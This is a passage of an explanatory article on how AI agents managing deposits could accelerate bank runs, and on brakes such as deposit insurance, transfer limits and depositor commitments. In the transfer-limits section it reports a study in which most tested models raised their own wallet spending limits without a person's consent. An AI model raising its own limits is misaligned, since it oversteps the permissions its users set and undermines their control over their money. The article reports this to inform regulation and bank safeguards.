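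US households held $5.4 trillion in checking accounts and cash in mid-2026, according to World Journal. If $1 trillion of that moved from accounts paying 0.1 percent interest to accounts paying 4 percent, savers would earn an extra $39 billion a year. Banks would have to pay most of that to keep or replace the deposits, and might lend less or charge more for loans.

This differs from a panic because a customer who moves to a better rate earns more interest whether or not others move too. The bank can also stop the outflow by raising its own rate, which may not help in a panic because customers doubt that the bank will be able to pay it.

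However, many agents following the same rule can turn a slow loss of deposits into a fast one. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to keep $1,000 in checking and move the rest to savings. Someone with $5,000 would move $4,000. If all the bank's customers had such balances, and a quarter of them, with savings accounts at other banks, gave this instruction on the same day, the bank would lose 20 percent of its deposits. In the example, that is everything the bank can pay at once, even though none of its customers doubted its safety.

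For now, this kind of delegation is small in scale. BTC-Echo reports about 69,000 active agents on x402, a payment standard for AI agents. Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar* reports that Bank of America analysts expect banks to develop their own AI tools, which would reduce the risk. A bank's own agent could move customers' idle cash into a higher-interest account at the same bank. The bank would pay some more interest but keep the deposits.

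### Warnings from officials

Officials have mostly warned about speed and about many agents reacting alike. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed AI and financial stability in *Agents of change* in June 2026. She said AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under stress, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech in Milan that agents could spot rate differences or warning signs immediately and move deposits faster than banks can manage their cash, according to BTC-Echo's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*. At a hearing in the US House of Representatives, the economist Simon Johnson said deposits could leave in "seconds, not minutes" once agents spot a weakness, according to a summary in Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate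 bank runs*. Both statements are predictions, and no known bank run has started with AI agents.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, published a report in 2025 on monitoring the use of AI in finance and the weaknesses it may create. Anand and colleagues likewise want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that investors use, because stress tests could otherwise miss the differences between those types.

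### Which brakes could help

**Deposit insurance** removes insured customers' reason to panic, because they get their money back even if the bank fails. In the US, it generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. If two-thirds of the followers' money in the example is insured, and the assistant advises only uninsured depositors to leave, 10 percent of deposits are withdrawn instead of 30, and the bank survives. But this works only if the assistant takes insurance into account, and in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, many insured depositors withdrew anyway. Insurance also doesn't stop agents from moving money to accounts with better rates.

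**Transfer limits** give the bank time. If agents can move at most 10 percent of a customer's original balance each day, the followers in the example withdraw 3 percent of all deposits a day and need seven days to exceed 20 percent. By then the bank may have sold loans or borrowed from the central bank. But a limit doesn't remove customers' reason to withdraw. In Fu and colleagues' simulation, the bank paid out at most a quarter of its original deposits per round and still usually failed. Limits can also block ordinary large payments, such as a down payment on a house, unless customers can approve exceptions themselves.

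The bank has to enforce the limit, because the model may not follow an instruction to stay within it. Barr cited a study by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without a person's consent. He called for stricter identity checks, approval of each transaction and clear limits on what agents may do. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, lists options including registering wallets controlled by agents, capping their transfers and preparing powers to cut agents off in an emergency.

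Voluntary random delays, which work well for servers, are unlikely to help in a panic. The first customers to withdraw get paid in full, so an agent that waits may cost its user money. The bank or a regulator would have to impose the delay on everyone.

**Refusing outside agents** stops automatic withdrawals, but customers can still follow an agent's advice by logging in and moving the money themselves. The extra step may slow them down enough to help. But a bank that suddenly blocks agents during a crisis may frighten customers, so it should set its rules in advance. Refusal also protects banks that pay poor rates. A less drastic option is to admit agents through one controlled channel, as an expert recommends in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The brokerage Robinhood already keeps the money agents can use in separate accounts, with limits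 and a switch that shuts the agent off.

**Cautious advice** can slow a run, and the assistant's provider controls how cautious the advice is. The assistant can check a worrying story against official sources and explain deposit insurance before it suggests any transfer. It can also recommend moving only the uninsured part of a deposit. A US customer with $300,000 in one account would move $50,000 instead of everything, which protects the customer just as well and withdraws much less from the bank.

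But a provider shouldn't tell every customer to keep their money in the bank. If the bank is insolvent, uninsured customers who follow that advice may all lose money at the same time. Deliberately giving customers different information would spread out withdrawals, but some would get worse advice than others. It is better for the assistant to base its advice on each customer's real circumstances, such as how much of their deposit is insured and what bills are due soon.

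**Commitments to stay** worked best in the simulations. Fu and colleagues let depositors form a coalition whose members agreed to keep their money in the bank and to give notice before leaving. The failure rate fell from 77 to 26 percent. When the bank itself asked depositors to commit without payment, the rate was 29 percent. It was higher, at 46 percent, when the bank offered to pay them, partly because the promised payments added to its debts. The agreements also gave agents more recent information than they had in the ordinary simulations, which may explain some of the improvement.

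Fixed-term deposits are a common form of such a commitment, but customers have to agree to them before a crisis. Support that comes late may not be enough. Large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic in March 2023 to restore confidence, but regulators closed it on May 1.
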